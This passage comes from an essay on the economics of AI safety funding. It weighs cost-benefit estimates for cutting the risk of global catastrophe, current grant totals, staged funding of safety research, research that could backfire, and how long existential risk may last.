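About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. So the package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting benefits to future generations or foreigners. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

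The weak step is the claim that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds like ours and arguing that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is a judgement, but it leaves some room for error, since the package would break even at about one in 1,600. The estimate is also of little use for judging AI spending alone, because about $300 billion of the cost is for defences against pandemics and only up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On the same assumptions, the AI part would break even if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

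The next table compares what the first $1 billion buys under the two sets of assumptions. A government that values a life at $10 million breaks even if $1 billion saves 100 lives.

| Assumption | Cut in the risk of catastrophe | American lives saved on average | Value at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 1 in 8.3 million | 41 | $0.4 billion |
| Break-even, if a catastrophe kills everyone | 1 in 3.4 million | 100 | $1 billion |
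| Shulman and Thornley's package | 1 in 400,000 | 454 | $4.5 billion |

The government's decision depends on which row is closest to the truth, and no experiment has shown which one that is. The probabilities in all three rows are small, but the argument is not fanatical, because the government would decide differently if the effect were a hundred times smaller.

Shulman and Thornley also think that governments shouldn't use the argument from future generations, because it would require policies that voters would reject. If losing the future is an overwhelming loss, a government should build sealed underground colonies and cut pensions and medical care to pay for slight reductions in risk. They argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much, and that people who care about the far future can persuade others to pay for extras, such as refuges.

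### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, doubts that the value of a life used in road safety can predict what a society will pay to prevent extinction. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), she looks at asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. She estimates that $3 billion of American spending cut the chance of a fatal strike on the United States by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, so the country paid only about $0.75 million for each life.

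At that value, Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth $136 billion and fail the test. But low spending doesn't prove that people value their lives less when everyone is at risk. Chevalier suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge, and notes that 60% of Americans in one survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority.

She also points out that a country can give a vaccine to its own citizens first but can't limit protection from extinction to them. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

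### What funders spend now

Nobody publishes a full total for AI safety spending. The best count of grants is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the funding platform Manifund. Its mid-2026 figures add up to about $0.55 billion of grants in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. The 2026 sum includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

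The digest leaves out governments and the AI companies' own research. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a programme for alignment research (work on making AI follow human intentions) with £27 million in total support. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a rough estimate from staffing and concluded that the companies' investment in safety roles looks negligible compared with the money going into more powerful systems.

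| Sum | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Grants for AI safety expected in 2026 | $1.8 billion |
| Jones's simple formula, with the cost spread over ten years | $34 billion |
| Spending that Jones's slides call straightforward to justify | $100 billion |
| 1% of US GDP, the minimum Jones gave Gilson | $310 billion |
| AI investment worldwide in 2026 | About $1 trillion |

Grants would have to rise about 19-fold to match even the corrected formula. Company spending might close some of that gap, but probably not most of it if Olson is right. The comparison doesn't show that the next $32 billion would be well spent, because researchers and good projects may be scarcer than money.

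Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Safety funding would therefore grow when the AI industry does well, which is probably when the danger is greatest, but the money may arrive too late for research that takes a long time.

### Safety research as an option

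Safety research is a form of insurance, much like energy research done in case gas becomes expensive. Much of it will prove unnecessary if advanced AI is easy to control or takes decades to arrive, but it will be valuable if advanced AI arrives sooner and is hard to control.

Suppose a government can spend $2 billion to develop a test for hidden aims in AI systems. It thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will build systems dangerous enough to need the test, a 10% chance that the test will work, and a 50% chance that developers will then use it. If all of this happens, the test cuts the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by 0.1 points. The expected benefit is

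0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001 × $100 trillion = $1 billion

or half the cost. But if the first $100 million shows whether the test works, the government will spend the other $1.9 billion only one time in ten. Its expected cost falls to $290 million, and the programme is worth $710 million. The chance that the programme prevents the disaster is only one in 100,000. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would lead the government to ignore it, although the government would be right to start.

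Funders can easily fund this kind of research in stages. Coefficient Giving's public list has 226 safety grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, and Manifund made 234, averaging about $26,000. A funder can stop after any grant, unlike a company that has signed a 15-year lease.

The hardest condition to meet is that somebody must act on the result. If the chance that developers use the test falls from 50% to 10%, the expected benefit drops to $200 million and the government should not start. In the energy example, a government that owns a cheaper power source will want to use it as soon as gas becomes expensive, and everyone can see the price of gas. An AI system may give no such clear signal, and the people who must respond to a warning work for companies that are racing each other.

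*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how organisations would respond together when prevention fails. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing illustrates the difficulty of coordination. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Regulators could force companies to act, but Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, thinks they have the authority to test advanced models but not yet the means to test for the right risks. Funding that helps regulators test for those risks raises the value of every other safety project.

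Waiting for more information makes less sense for AI safety than for data centres, because the difficulty of making AI safe is a technical uncertainty in Pindyck's sense. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adds that knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. He models a single AI company over the same 18 months as his work on racing labs. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received in that time. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

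These figures again depend on assumptions about the risks and the effect of research. If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, one company or its regulator could change the chance of disaster by ten percentage points or more.

### What one donor can do

Critics of safety donations usually have private donors in mind, and these donors have far less influence. If Shulman and Thornley's package works as they expect, contributing $5,000 to it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about one in 80 billion.

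As with the million donors, her effect is tiny only because she pays a tiny part of the total. Each life saved costs the same for her as for the government. The whole package saves at least five million lives worldwide on average, so each costs at most $80,000, far below the $7 million that a US agency would pay.

But a donor can compare her gift with global health instead of road safety. In Wilkinson's example, $2,000 spent on bednets prevents a death for certain, which makes $80,000 a life look expensive. A comment on the essay *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, which discusses Jones's paper, similarly argues that the same money would save far more lives in global health, and with near-certainty. To match $2,000 a life, the $10 billion for AI would have to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points by itself.

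A donor could believe that, especially if the best AI projects are much better than the average one. Otherwise, safety compares favourably only if she counts future lives. If one in ten global catastrophes also ended humanity, and a trillion people would otherwise live later, the package's cost per life would fall to about $3,800. With ten trillion people, it would be about $400. Without counting future lives, a government can therefore justify safety spending more easily than a philanthropist, who has cheaper ways to save people alive today.

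### Work that backfires

A safety method that makes a model more obedient also makes it easier to sell, and the extra revenue could pay for faster development. Chevalier worries that if the United States restricted AI at great cost, other countries might take more risks.

Suppose a share h of the package's spending backfires, raising the risk by as much as the same money would have lowered it. The benefit is then multiplied by 1 − 2h. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the package fails the cost-benefit test once h exceeds 19%. With their preferred figure of a 0.5-point cut in risk and the other figures unchanged, it fails once h exceeds 44%.

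Donors can choose work that is less likely to speed up AI. Testing finished systems for regulators is probably less likely to do so than research into better training methods. Gan finds that a company loses little by fixing its safety budget before it knows how safety research works, unless the research also makes AI more capable. He also notes that outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. A funder can lower the risk further by paying for a project in stages and stopping if developers start using its results mainly to build stronger models.

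Funding in stages helps less with judging the effect on the risk of disaster, because nobody can observe that effect. A funder can check whether a test detects a hidden aim that researchers have planted in a model, but not whether the test has made extinction less likely. But if $1 billion has to cut the risk by one in 3.4 million to break even, she can still ask whether a particular programme could plausibly do that, and refuse to fund it if she has to invent a reason to think so.

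### How long the danger lasts

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that estimates of the far future's value are inflated, partly because they ignore the risks that later generations will face. Suppose every century brings a 20% risk of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it will last five centuries on average, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% therefore adds a tenth of that, or half a century, to humanity's expected lifespan.

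The same holds for any constant risk r. Humanity can expect 1/r centuries if it survives this one, so removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds

f × r × (1/r) = f centuries

If the risk of extinction stays the same in every century, removing all of this century's risk adds only one century of human life on average. That would still be an enormous good, but it is far less than the ten million years that Bostrom equates with cutting the risk by one percentage point. The higher someone thinks the lasting risk is, the less she should expect humanity to gain by surviving this century.

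Defenders reply that the present may be unusually dangerous. If humanity learned to control AI and the risk then fell to one in a million per century, people who survived this century could expect a million more centuries. The same cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 10%, would then add 100,000 centuries on average. A donor who thinks this scenario has only a 1% chance of being right would still expect the cut to add about 1,000 centuries.

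So Thorstad's objection greatly reduces the value of the far future only for someone who is nearly sure that the danger will last. But it does show that the astronomical figures depend on a forecast about the coming centuries for which there is little evidence. Jones's formula and the cost-benefit test don't depend on that forecast, and Shulman and Thornley's $517 billion would hardly change if humanity were certain to die out in 2150.
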